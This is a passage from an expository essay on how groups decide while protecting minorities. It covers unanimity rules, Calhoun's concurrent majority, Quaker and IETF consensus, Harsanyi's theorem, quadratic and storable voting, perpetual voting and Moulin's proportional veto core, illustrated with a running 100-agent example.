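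An earlier version of Dasgupta and Maskin's paper supports unanimity in a different way. Its second theorem drops neutrality, for groups that want to favour the status quo, and keeps four requirements: the Pareto property, anonymity, a group ranking that is always transitive, and a form of independence, which means that the group's preference between two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.

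Unanimity with an order of precedence does best under these requirements. The group lists the options in a fixed order, with the status quo at the top. It compares the first option with the second, and replaces the first only if every agent prefers the second. It then compares the winner with the third option, and continues to the end of the list.

The theorem compares unanimity with any other rule that breaks even splits consistently, meaning that if x wins an even split against y, and y wins one against z, then x also wins one against z. For any such rule, there is an order of precedence for which unanimity meets the four requirements on every domain where the other rule does. If the two rules ever give different results on a domain where unanimity meets the requirements, there is another domain where unanimity meets them and the other rule does not.

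Even so, unanimity can fail, and the order of precedence can determine whether it does. Suppose group C leaves the 100-agent example, and the order is s, x, y, z. Group B prefers s to x, so s beats x. Group A prefers x to y, so x beats y. But all the remaining agents prefer y to s, so y beats s, and the group's preferences form a cycle. If the order is s, y, z, x instead, the cycle disappears and y beats every other option.

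Somebody therefore has to choose the order, and the theorem does not determine which order is fair. It also does not show that unanimity is better than majority rule. Each rule is the most robust for a group that accepts that rule's requirements, so the choice between them depends on whether the group ought to be neutral between change and the status quo.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

Buchanan wanted unanimity most of all for the choice of a constitution. According to Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023), he expected people to agree unanimously on rules that would then let ordinary policy pass with less than unanimity. Card players can agree on the rules of a game before the deal because none of them knows who will hold which cards. Buchanan and Tullock admit that this breaks down when people can predict which side they will be on. They write that their analysis has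 little relevance to a society divided by class, race or religion into lasting blocs, if one bloc already has the advantage.

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina who died in 1850, designed a system for a society divided into lasting blocs. In *A Disquisition on Government* (reprinted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Union and Liberty*), he distinguished two kinds of majority. A numerical majority is more than half of all voters. A concurrent majority exists when each major interest in the community consents separately, through its own majority or another body that represents it. This gives each interest a veto.

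If groups A, B and C each counted as an interest, a proposal would need at least 28 votes from A, 16 from B and 8 from C. As few as 52 agents could pass it, barely more than simple majority rule requires. But eight agents from C could block it.

Calhoun argued that a numerical majority is only a part of the people, and has the same tendency to abuse power as a king. He thought alternation between parties merely changes who does the oppressing. He also distrusted written limits on government, because the majority will interpret them loosely and the minority strictly, and the majority controls the government that enforces them. A veto, by contrast, gives a minority the means to defend itself.

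Calhoun rejected Madison's hope that a large republic would make oppressive majorities less likely. Myers and Read explain in *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* that Calhoun thought a republic's size made it easier for a majority in one region to exploit a minority in another. His example was the tariff, which favoured northern manufacturers over southern planters.

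Calhoun argued that a government with so many vetoes could still act, because people compromise when they have to. For example, twelve jurors usually reach a verdict because the law requires them to agree. He also pointed to the Six Nations, a Native American confederacy whose 42 council members each had a veto, and to Poland, where a single member of parliament could cancel every measure of the session. By his account, the Polish system lasted more than two centuries, although he granted that foreign powers eventually exploited it to control the election of kings.

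Juries are a poor comparison for political blocs, because jurors have no personal stake in the verdict. Blocs have a stake in what is decided, and some would rather see the state collapse than compromise. After Bosnia's first post-communist elections in 1990, three nationalist parties shared a government in which each could veto any proposal. They passed no laws, according to Peter Emerson's *Majority Rule*, an article that itself argues for consensus politics.

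A more serious objection concerns who gets a veto. Calhoun, who defended slavery as a "positive good", wanted to give one to the slaveholding states but not to the people they enslaved. Myers and Read describe the resulting charge that his theory protected only privileged minorities. The charge would apply even without his views on slavery, because someone must decide which interests count, and a minority within a recognised interest can still be outvoted by that interest's own majority.

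### Consensus without voting

Quakers, members of the Religious Society of Friends, make decisions in a meeting for business without voting. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Discernment, Clearness and Decision Making* describes the procedure. A clerk listens to the discussion and proposes a statement of the "sense of the meeting". Members suggest improvements, and the clerk asks whether the group can unite with the result. If it can, the meeting records the decision in a minute, which is read back to the members for their approval.

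A member who disagrees with a proposal can state a concern and then withdraw it, or can "stand aside", which means still disagreeing but letting the meeting go forward. Members who stand aside are expected to give their reasons, and to support the decision if the meeting adopts it. *Michael Sheeran* (2003), a set of notes on Sheeran's study of Quaker decisions, also lists a stronger response, which is to declare oneself "unable to unite" with the proposal.

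This last response doesn't automatically stop the meeting. The Philadelphia guidance allows the meeting to wait, drop the matter or, usually after a long effort to reach unity, go ahead. Montreal Quakers give the example of one objector in a group of 30, where the clerk may, as a last resort, ask whether anyone else sees spiritual weight in the objection. If nobody does, the meeting proceeds. Flushing Monthly Meeting notes, however, that the old policy stays in force if a meeting cannot unite. A lone Quaker therefore has less power to block a decision than a lone voter under the unanimity rule, but more than a lone voter under majority rule.

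The Philadelphia Quakers distinguish their method from secular consensus. They ask members to set their preferences aside and seek God's will together, and describe their aim as "unity, not unanimity".

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, makes decisions by what it calls rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, rather than whether everyone is happy with it. If engineers are choosing between formats A and B, asking whether everyone is happy will draw objections to both, and the group will seem deadlocked. Asking whether anyone cannot live with format A separates people who would merely have preferred something else from people who think the format won't work.

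The group must then address each serious objection but need not accept it. Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is more complicated than protocol Y. The others agree, but answer that they already have working code similar to X and that switching to an untested design would be risky. If the chair judges that the group has truly considered the point and that the vast majority think the trade-off is worth making, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the engineer still objects, and the engineer can appeal that decision.

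The chair may not reach this judgement by counting heads. Participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal to give a sense of the room, but the hum doesn't decide the outcome. Resnick holds that five people for and a hundred against might still be rough consensus. This makes sense if the test is whether the group has answered the objections, but it also gives the chair a great deal of power.

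Quakers and internet engineers both assume that they are trying to discover something: God's will for the Quakers, a design that works for the engineers. An objection is then useful information, and a good reply can resolve it. In the 100-agent example, discussion might help the agents invent a fifth option or arrange a payment, but no argument will show the members of group C that they are mistaken in preferring s.

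### When dissenters only pretend to agree

Consensus puts pressure on dissenters, because the discussion won't end until they give in. Critics therefore suspect that some only pretend to agree, as dissenters in the medieval councils may have done. A vote at least records how many people were opposed.

Resnick accepts that tired objectors may tell the others to do whatever they want, but calls this capitulation rather than consensus. The objection is still unanswered, and the group must deal with it even if the people who raised it no longer wish to discuss it. Quaker practice instead makes dissent easier to admit. Members can stand aside without stopping the decision, and can choose whether the minutes will name them.

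These replies work best for objections that someone has already voiced, because a chair can't answer a concern that a frightened or deferential member never mentions. Quaker guidance may even encourage silence, since New England Yearly Meeting asks members with strong reservations to consider whether those reservations come from stubbornness or personal preference. Resnick also concedes that the IETF often falls short of its own standard and lets the majority win without considering the minority's concerns.

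Resnick condemns another kind of false agreement, in which two engineers each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal and both proposals go into the standard. Buchanan and Tullock would call this logrolling and expect both engineers to gain. They would be right if the objections expressed preferences, but if the objections identified real faults, the standard now contains both faults and everyone who uses it has to deal with them.

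## The case for weighing how strongly agents care

Logrolling lets agents give way on questions they care little about so they can win the ones they care about more. Some economists want the decision rule itself to allow this trade-off, because they think majority tyranny arises when votes ignore how strongly people care. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) argue that one person, one vote gives everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome but "fails to give proportional weight" to people with more at stake.

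### An intense minority

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl described a case in which a bare majority slightly prefers x, while a minority almost as large very strongly prefers y. He thought that people who accept majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable in this case, and that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted and can't face bridge, a film or more music. They write that some theorists would find it obvious that the group should sit and chat, as Mr Smith wants, even if the other three all prefer the same alternative.

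Kendall and Carey deny that a preference should win just because it is intense. They worry that a group that ignores intense preferences will lose the cooperation of the people who hold them. They also complain that Dahl appealed to stability and gave no ethical reason for departing from majority rule. The political theorist Henry Mayo, whom they quote, granted that in such artificial terms it would offend common sense to let a lukewarm majority overrule passionate dissenters. But Mayo thought the case would not arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities, so the problem may remain for them.

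### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

A year before Dahl's book, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) made an ethical argument in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. He derived a rule for group decisions from agents' choices between lotteries, which are options whose possible results have known probabilities.

Such choices show how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. In the 100-agent example, each agent in group A gives x a utility of 10, y a utility of 8 and s a utility of 0. This can mean that the agent is indifferent between getting y for certain and taking an 80% chance of x with a 20% chance of s. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. An agent who has them prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

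The theorem has three premises. Every agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The group's own ranking of lotteries also has this form. And the group's ranking has the Pareto property, including the requirement that if every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. It follows that the group's utility for any option x is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities:

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

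where u₀ is the group's utility, each a is the weight of one agent, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

To see why, suppose two agents get utilities of 10 and 0 from option p, 0 and 10 from option q, and 5 each from option r. A coin toss between p and q gives each agent an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and r, and the group must be too. The group's utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for p and q, so its utility for r must equal that average. The same reasoning applied to other mixtures shows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

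Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026). *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a group still ranks options by something close to a weighted sum even if it slightly violates the Pareto property.

The theorem does not determine the weights, so an argument for equal weights needs further premises. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no natural unit, so 10, 8, 4 and 0 and 100, 80, 40 and 0 describe group A's choices equally well. Multiplying an agent's utilities by ten and dividing its weight by ten gives the same group ranking. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) stresses that the theorem provides only some set of nonnegative weights, and that adding up utilities requires comparisons between people.

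These utilities also may not measure how much agents care. Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that the utilities only reflect attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi rejected this, but the theorem can't settle the dispute because it holds whatever the utilities measure.

### When the majority and the sum agree

In the 100-agent example the weights are equal, so the group can simply add:

| Option | Group A (55) | Group B (30) | Group C (15) | Sum |
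|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 550 | 0 | 0 | 550 |
| y | 440 | 300 | 60 | 800 |
| z | 220 | 210 | 90 | 520 |
| s | 0 | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Option y has the highest sum, but majority rule selects x, and unanimity without payments leaves s in place. In a move from x to y, each agent in group A loses only 2 units, while each agent in B gains 10 and each in C gains 4.

With two options, majority rule and the sum agree unless the minority cares enough more to make up for its smaller numbers. In a 90–10 vote, minority members would have to care more than nine times as much, on average, as majority members. In a 51–49 vote, 5% more is enough. The vote between x and y is 55 to 45 for x, but the agents who prefer y have four times as much at stake on average, so y has a much larger sum than x.

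In a large group where strength of preference is unrelated to which side an agent is on, the average strength will be about equal on both sides, so majority rule will usually pick the option with the higher total. The case for weighing strength therefore depends on how often minorities care more than majorities.

### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, agents buy votes, and v votes cost v² units of currency. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4, and ten cost 100. The option with more votes wins.

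An agent should keep buying votes until the next small fraction of a vote costs more than it is worth. If the agent gains utility u when its side wins, and each extra vote raises the chance of winning by p, an extra vote is worth pu. Since v votes cost v² in total, an agent with v votes pays for more at a rate of 2v. It therefore stops when 2v = pu, at v = pu/2 votes. If p is the same for everyone, each agent's votes are proportional to how much it cares, and counting votes amounts to adding utilities.

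Suppose utility is measured in units such that each agent buys one vote per unit at stake in the choice between x and y. Each agent in group A buys 2 votes for x, each in B buys 10 for y, and each in C buys 4 for y. Option y wins by 360 votes to 110, which reverses the majority's decision.

The price of v votes has to be v² for agents to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If every vote cost the same, an agent would buy either none or as many as it could afford, and the agents that cared most would decide the outcome. If v votes cost v³, an agent that cared nine times as much as another would buy only three times as many votes. Suppose 70 agents each gain 1 unit from a measure and 30 each lose 3. The measure does more harm than good, and quadratic voting defeats it by 90 votes to 70, but with cubic prices it would pass by 70 to about 52.

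This explanation is a little too simple. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, shows that p differs between agents once each responds to what the others do. The paper still proves that, under its assumptions, the rule approaches full efficiency as the group grows.

Agents can also vote with tokens instead of money, each getting an equal budget to spend across several issues. With 100 tokens, an agent can cast 10 votes on one issue, 5 on each of four, or 1 on each of a hundred. Because the budgets are equal, the votes show which issues an agent cares about most, but not whether it cares about the whole agenda more than other agents do.

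Other voting systems give agents points to divide among options, and each extra vote for an option takes the same number of points. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let 1,703 voters distribute 10 points each among 33 local projects. Pournaras (2025) explains in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that voters had to support at least three projects, so that nobody could put everything on one. Quadratic voting discourages such concentration without forbidding it, because each extra vote for an option takes more points than the last.

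### Storable votes

In 2005, the economist Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler system called storable votes, which lets agents save votes from some decisions and use them on others.

If three Reds and two Blues disagree on each of five decisions, the Reds win all five under majority rule. The result can change if each agent instead has five votes to use whenever it likes. If the Reds cast three votes on every decision, the Blues can win the two they care about most by putting five votes on each. The Reds could protect the decisions that matter most to them, but they can't protect all five, because the Blues can put ten votes on any decision and the Reds' fifteen votes are enough to match that only once.

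The Blues will still lose most of the time. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman conclude in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2008) that a majority can typically outvote a systematic minority, but that the minority can win occasionally by saving its votes for the issues it thinks most important. This is roughly what a defender of the sum should want, since the minority is most likely to win when it cares a lot and the majority has used its votes on other issues.

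For large elections, Casella recommends giving each voter one regular vote on every issue and a single bonus vote to add to any one issue. This version can't help a very small minority. In a group of 100, 30 agents who all use their bonus votes on the same issue have 60 votes, so they lose to the other 70 agents even if those agents use no bonus votes on it.

### Giving more weight to agents who have lost

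Perpetual voting, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, gives more weight to agents who have lost earlier decisions. This helps a persistent minority without requiring it to save anything. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who go out together every week and want to choose fairly over time without knowing what anyone will want in future.

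Suppose each agent's weight is one plus the number of decisions it has lost, and ties go to the Reds. The three Reds and two Blues, who still disagree every time, then get these results:

| Decision | Total weight of Reds | Total weight of Blues | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Reds |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Blues |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | Reds |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Reds |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | Blues |

The Blues are two fifths of the group and win two fifths of the decisions. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, use this kind of proportionality to compare rules. A lower quota, for instance, requires a bloc to win at least its proportional share of decisions, rounded down. Researchers also measure "dry spells", the number of times in a row an agent can lose. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes the aim as giving all parts of the electorate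 a reasonable expectation of winning at some point, so that they keep taking part.

Perpetual voting counts how often agents lose but not how much each loss matters to them. The Blues might win a decision they hardly care about and lose the one they care about most. A majority that controls the agenda could schedule something trivial whenever the Blues are due to win. Agents can also gain voting weight dishonestly by claiming to oppose an option that is sure to pass. Storable votes work better when stakes are unequal, though perpetual voting is better for a bloc that loses a little every time.

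### Tests in California and Colorado

In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2019) tested both systems on four propositions under consideration for California's 2016 ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public votes on infrastructure. Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and randomly assigned each to one system. Participants stated their position on each proposition and divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was to them.

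One group then placed a bonus vote. The other chose between four votes weighted 1 each, three weighted 1.2 each, two weighted 1.5 each, or one weighted 2. These weights are close to those under quadratic voting. In both groups, every proposition had the same result as under simple majority rule.

A single election in each group can't show how often the systems would differ, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates at random from each group's answers. They scored each system on a scale where 0% is the expected result of tossing a coin and 100% means the side with more points always wins. The figures below come from simulations they adjusted to make opinion on immigration similar in the two groups.

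| Result | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 29% | 38% |
| Score of majority rule with the same voters | 84% | 91% |
| Score of the new system | 91% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority win that reduced total welfare | 22% | 17% |

The last row counts only simulations in which a minority won. Some of these losses happened because people used their bonus votes on issues that mattered more to the other side. On immigration, opponents who used the bonus vote had given the issue 44 points on average, compared with 56 for supporters.

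The gains are modest, and the differences in average scores were not statistically significant in the unadjusted simulations. Because the 100-point scale gives every participant the same total stake, the experiment tests whether the systems reflect people's priorities, but it can't detect a voter who cares more than others about everything.

Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) had more encouraging results in an earlier study, *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*. They used voters' answers about real contests to estimate the effect of a bonus vote. A minority with particularly strong preferences had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest, and when it won, total welfare had an 85–95% chance of rising.

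Colorado's legislators have used quadratic voting for real decisions. In 2019 the state had about $40 million for new programmes and a backlog of bills that would have cost more than $120 million (The Colorado Sun, 2019). The year before, each Democrat in the state House had cast 15 equal votes, and many bills ended up with similar totals, in what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob". In 2019, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 Democrats each had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent all 100 on one bill, and a bill on equal pay for women came clearly first.

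The poll was advisory, and party leaders funded some bills that ranked low. Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and tax refunds, received few votes. Hansen thought members had sensibly saved their tokens because those proposals would go ahead anyway. If so, a low total did not always mean weak support. Senate Democrats ranked the bills instead, and Senator Rachel Zenzinger found that method more straightforward.

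*Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, by RadicalxChange, which helped run the polls, says the polls gave leaders clear priorities over five years. That is an advantage over the "big blob". But the 2019 poll did not test whether quadratic voting protects minorities from majorities, because only members of the majority party took part.

### Can anyone compare strengths?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932, as Arrow did later, that comparing one person's utility with another's is meaningless, because nobody can observe two minds and measure both on the same scale. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make such comparisons constantly. Someone with a spare concert ticket will consider which friend would enjoy it most, and can make a reasonable guess from what they know about each friend's tastes and experience, and about how people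 with such tastes respond to music. The guess may be wrong, especially across cultures, but that doesn't make the comparison meaningless.

Harsanyi admits the method has limits. A person who sees nothing in an esoteric form of abstract art may never tell whether its admirers enjoy it greatly or deceive themselves. He thinks few political decisions depend on cases like this.

Ranking options by the sum of utilities requires comparing agents' gains and losses, but not how well off they are. For example, adding 5 to an agent's utility for every option doesn't change the ranking. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng suggests using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as the unit for these comparisons. This would make the measurement more definite, but the claim that each such increase is worth the same in everybody is a moral assumption.

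A rough comparison is often enough. In the 100-agent example, y has the highest sum unless the agents in one group count much more than the others. For x to win, each agent in group A would have to count more than 3.3 times as much as the others, and for s to win, each agent in group C would have to count more than 6.6 times as much. Majority rule has the same problem, because it gives every preference the same weight regardless of what is at stake.

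### Exaggeration, wealth and collusion

If a group asks its members for numbers and adds them up, the members have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the agents in group A report 10 for x and 0 for everything else. The sum for y falls from 800 to 360, and x wins with 550. Even if every agent in B and C also exaggerated and gave y 10 points, y would reach only 450. Limiting the scale to ten points therefore doesn't prevent this, and a majority that exaggerates gets the same result as under majority rule.

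Quadratic voting addresses this objection by making exaggeration expensive. An agent that cares enough to cast 2 votes would pay 4 for them, but would pay 100 if it exaggerated and cast 10. Storable votes also discourage exaggeration, since a vote used on one issue is no longer available for another.

Charging real money for votes favours rich agents, because they give up less by spending the same amount. Quadratic voting reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The cost is the square of the number of votes, so a hundred times as much money buys ten times as many votes. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) cites research suggesting that in very unequal societies, ordinary voting or quadratic voting with an artificial currency may be more efficient than quadratic voting with real money. Giving every agent the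 same number of tokens is a good answer to the problem of wealth, but it measures only each agent's priorities.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Ten votes cost one agent 100 tokens, but ten agents that cast one vote each pay only 10 in total. An agent that cares strongly about an issue can therefore gain by paying nine indifferent agents to vote its way. The same work on blockchain voting cites an analysis that found quadratic voting less resistant to collusion than flat-price voting.

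A secret ballot makes such deals risky, because the buyer can't check how the others voted. But legislators owe the public an account of their votes. In Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024), the judge called quadratic voting a lawful and useful tool but ruled that Colorado's anonymous polls were subject to the state's open-meetings law. If a legislature complies by publishing every ballot, vote traders can check whether the others kept their side of the deal.

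### Small gains for many and a grave loss for one

Suppose a measure would give 99 agents one unit of utility each and take 90 units from the remaining agent. It would raise total utility by 9, so it would pass if the group added up utilities. It would also pass under quadratic voting if each agent bought votes in proportion to its stake. A large enough group could outweigh one agent in this way however much that agent stood to lose. An agent with extremely strong preferences could also outweigh everyone else, a possibility that some writers take seriously for digital minds.

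A defender can fairly answer that majority rule is worse on this point, because it would pass the measure even if the one agent lost 9,000 units. Harsanyi went further and asked what rule people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. Such a person would expect to gain 0.09 units from the measure, so they would accept it.

Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would choose principles that protect the worst-off. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that critics have asked how anybody could know that all rational people would accept either answer. The disagreement matters less in the 100-agent example, where concern for the worst-off also counts against the majority's choice of x. The worst-off agents get 0 under x or s and 4 under y or z.

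People who reject the sum must still say which premise of Harsanyi's theorem is false. With equal weights, the group must be indifferent between giving two agents 5 each and giving one 10 and the other nothing. It must also be indifferent between giving the 10 to one agent outright and tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both agents a fair chance, as drawing lots does in the lifeboat. If Diamond was right, a group may care how it distributes chances, and its preferences need not follow expected utility.

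Other writers accept the sum only for ordinary decisions. Casella and Sanchez, for example, leave the protection of basic rights to the courts and propose their voting systems for other questions. A group that divides decisions this way must decide which interests count as basic rights before anyone votes.

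## The case for minority vetoes and protected rights

A group can protect minorities without first agreeing on a list of basic rights if it lets any large enough set of agents block the options they like least. Calhoun's concurrent majority provided a similar veto, but only for recognised interests. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin described a rule that lets any agents who dislike the same option join together to block it, with their power depending only on how many they are.

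### The proportional veto core

Under Moulin's rule, a coalition that makes up a share p of the agents can block an option if all its members prefer the same other options to it, and those options make up more than a share 1 − p of all the options. The options that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core.

The 100-agent example has four options. Group B, with 30% of the agents, prefers y, z and s to x. Those three options are 75% of the list, which is more than the 70% of agents outside B, so B can block x. Group A, with 55% of the agents, prefers x and y to z. Those two options are 50% of the list, which is more than the 45% of agents outside A, so A can block z. A can block s in the same way, which leaves only y.

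Group C can't block anything alone. Its members rank x last, but the three options they prefer to it are only 0.75 of the list, and a group of 15 needs more than 0.85 to block an option. C avoids x only because B objects to it too. If B's members had the same preferences as A's, x would be the only option in the core, and C would get its worst result. With four options, it takes more than a quarter of the agents to block even one, but with ten, C could block its least favourite.

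*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives Moulin's formula for how many options a group of agents can rule out however the others vote. With m options, a group that makes up a share p of the agents can rule out ⌈mp⌉ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. In the example, A can rule out two options, B one and C none, which leaves one. Moulin proved that at least one option always remains.

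He also proved that no rule can guarantee every group more than this, because if each group could block a larger share of the options than its share of the agents, sometimes no option would be left. Even an equal share is too much when the numbers divide exactly. For example, 100 agents choosing among four options might form four groups of 25, each ranking a different option last. If any 25 agents could block one option, the groups would block all four.

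The agents who block an option must also agree on what they would rather have. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives the example of two voters, one ranking three candidates a, b, c and the other ranking them c, b, a. Each can block its last choice, which leaves b. If they could also block b because each prefers a different candidate to it, no candidate would remain.

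Whether a minority should have the power to block an option depends on the decision. Ianovski and Kondratev imagine that 60 people rank three options a, b, c, while 40 rank them b, c, a. The 40 can block a, so b wins. If the options are candidates for president, b may find it hard to govern against the wishes of 60% of the public. If they are times for a meeting, b is probably better, because a would leave the hall half empty. If they are terms for ending an armed conflict, a settlement that 40% of people consider the worst of the three is unlikely to stop the violence.

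The core often contains several options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that when many agents rank a few options at random, the core contains half of them on average. They therefore propose picking one by having agents gradually "eat" the options they like least. Suppose each option in the 100-agent example starts with 100 units, and each agent removes one unit a minute from its least-liked remaining option. Group A finishes s after 1.8 minutes and moves on to z. Groups B and C finish x after 2.2 minutes. Then B joins A in eating z while C starts on y. Option z disappears after 3.1 minutes, so y is chosen.

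### How the list of options affects the result

With only two options, the veto core is the same as simple majority rule, because blocking either one takes more than half the agents. If the list contained only x and y, x would win. Adding z and s lets B and C block x, even though neither z nor s can win.

Whoever writes the list can exploit this. Suppose group A adds two proposals nearly identical to x. There are now six options, and B and C together can rule out only two of the three versions of x. Group A can block y, because it prefers half the list to y. So some version of x wins. A majority that can add proposals freely can remove most of the protection the veto core offers.

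Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) discuss this dependence on the list in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They want to use the veto core to choose among statements that a language model writes to express what a divided population has in common. If the model writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and insults a minority once, just over 1% of the population can block the insult, because it is so rare. The researchers accept that the model's range of statements must be broadly acceptable to the people voting, which moves part of the dispute to the choice of model.

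Another weakness appears when there are more options than agents. Suppose four friends are choosing among five restaurants. Each friend hates a different one of the first four and likes the other three. They all dislike the fifth and rank it second to last. Each can block the restaurant they hate, so the veto core leaves only the fifth, which nobody likes, although each of the others would have pleased three of the four friends.

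The idea also extends to groups that adopt several proposals at once. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, compare a buffet with a department's code of ten rules for supervising doctoral students. Guests can ignore the dishes they dislike, so the buffet only needs to include some dishes that each group enjoys. Everyone in the department must follow the whole code, so a group may care more about keeping bad rules out than getting good ones in. In their version of the veto core, a group can limit how many of the options it dislikes are chosen. For example, suppose a department will adopt two of five proposed rules, and more than half the members prefer both A and B to both C and D. Those members can prevent the department from adopting both C and D.

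### Measuring majority power and veto power

Many ordinary voting rules also give groups some power to block options. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2019) measures this veto power by the smallest share of voters who can be sure of defeating all of their least-liked options. It measures majority power by the smallest share who can be sure of electing one of their favourites. In both cases, a smaller share means more power.

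The table gives some of their results for four options. Each figure is a share that the group must exceed. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. Black's rule picks the option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, or the Borda winner if none does. Under anti-plurality voting, each agent votes against one option, and the option with the fewest votes against it wins.

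| Rule | To elect its favourite | To defeat its two worst | To defeat its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plurality voting | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Black's rule | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Borda count | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Anti-plurality voting | Never certain | Never certain | 25% |
| Proportional veto core | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Voting rules that give majorities more power usually also give groups more power to veto options, because a group that defeats its three worst options out of four elects its favourite. The veto core, the Borda count and Black's rule are partial exceptions, since they make it relatively hard for a majority to impose its favourites and relatively easy for a group to defeat options it dislikes.

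Under anti-plurality voting, each agent votes against one option, and a quarter of the agents can defeat an option if they all vote against it. That figure can overstate how well the rule protects minorities, because if a group dislikes two options and all its members vote against the same one, the other may win.

Kondratev and Nesterov recommend Black's rule to societies that care about minorities, partly because the veto core often leaves several winners and is easy to manipulate. This advice is hard to accept because, in the 100-agent example, Black's rule elects x, which beats every other option, even though 45 agents rank it last. Under the veto core, any 26 of those 45 could block x.

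### Rules between majority rule and the veto core

A group can also use a rule between the two extremes. In *k-ApprovalVeto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) study a family of rules that give each agent k approvals and k vetoes. Each agent's approvals add one point to each of its k favourite options. The agents then use their vetoes one at a time. Starting from the agent's least-liked remaining option and moving up, a veto eliminates options with no points until it reaches one that has points, then removes a point from that option.

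With k = 1, the approvals in the 100-agent example give x 55 points, y 30, s 15 and z none. Groups B and C use all 45 of their vetoes on x. Group A's 55 vetoes are enough to eliminate s, z and y, and its last ten go to x, which is then the only option left. With k = 2, x still has 55 points, but y has 85, z has 45 and s has 15. B and C now have 90 vetoes between them, so they can eliminate x, and y wins. y also wins with k = 3 and k = 4. When k equals the number of options, the possible winners are exactly the options in the veto core.

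Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that protection increases with k. If more than 1/k of the agents rank the same option last, it can't win. If more than 2/k of them rank the same two options at the bottom, neither can win, and so on. These are minimum guarantees. With k = 2, protection is guaranteed only for groups of more than half the agents, but B's 30 agents could have eliminated x without C's help because x had so few approvals.

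Greater protection can reduce total welfare. Kizilkaya and Kempe measure how bad a result is for an agent by the agent's distance from the winning option, as if agents and options were points on a map. In the worst case with four options, the agents' total distance from the winner is 3 times their total distance from the best option for k = 1, 5 times for k = 2 and 7 times for k = 3 or 4. These worst cases may be far from typical. In the 100-agent example, raising k from 1 to 2 increases total utility from 550 to 800.

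Kizilkaya and Kempe also consider a measure that counts only the agent with the highest cost. In the worst case, this cost is 3 times the lowest achievable one, whatever the value of k, so more vetoes give the worst-off agent no better guarantee. They leave the discrepancy as an open question.

### Collective consent

Sometimes a group only needs to decide which options are acceptable. A medical review board, for instance, may permit several treatments and leave the choice to doctors. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues call this collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). Each agent states how good each option is and whether it consents to that option. The group can then permit any number of options, including none.

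Three reasons for blocking an option are that too few agents consent to it, that it burdens a minority disproportionately, and that a clearly better option exists. A simple threshold, such as consent from half the agents, addresses only the first. It treats scattered, mild objections the same as those of a united minority that ranks the option near the bottom. The veto core protects that minority but may permit options that hardly anyone accepts.

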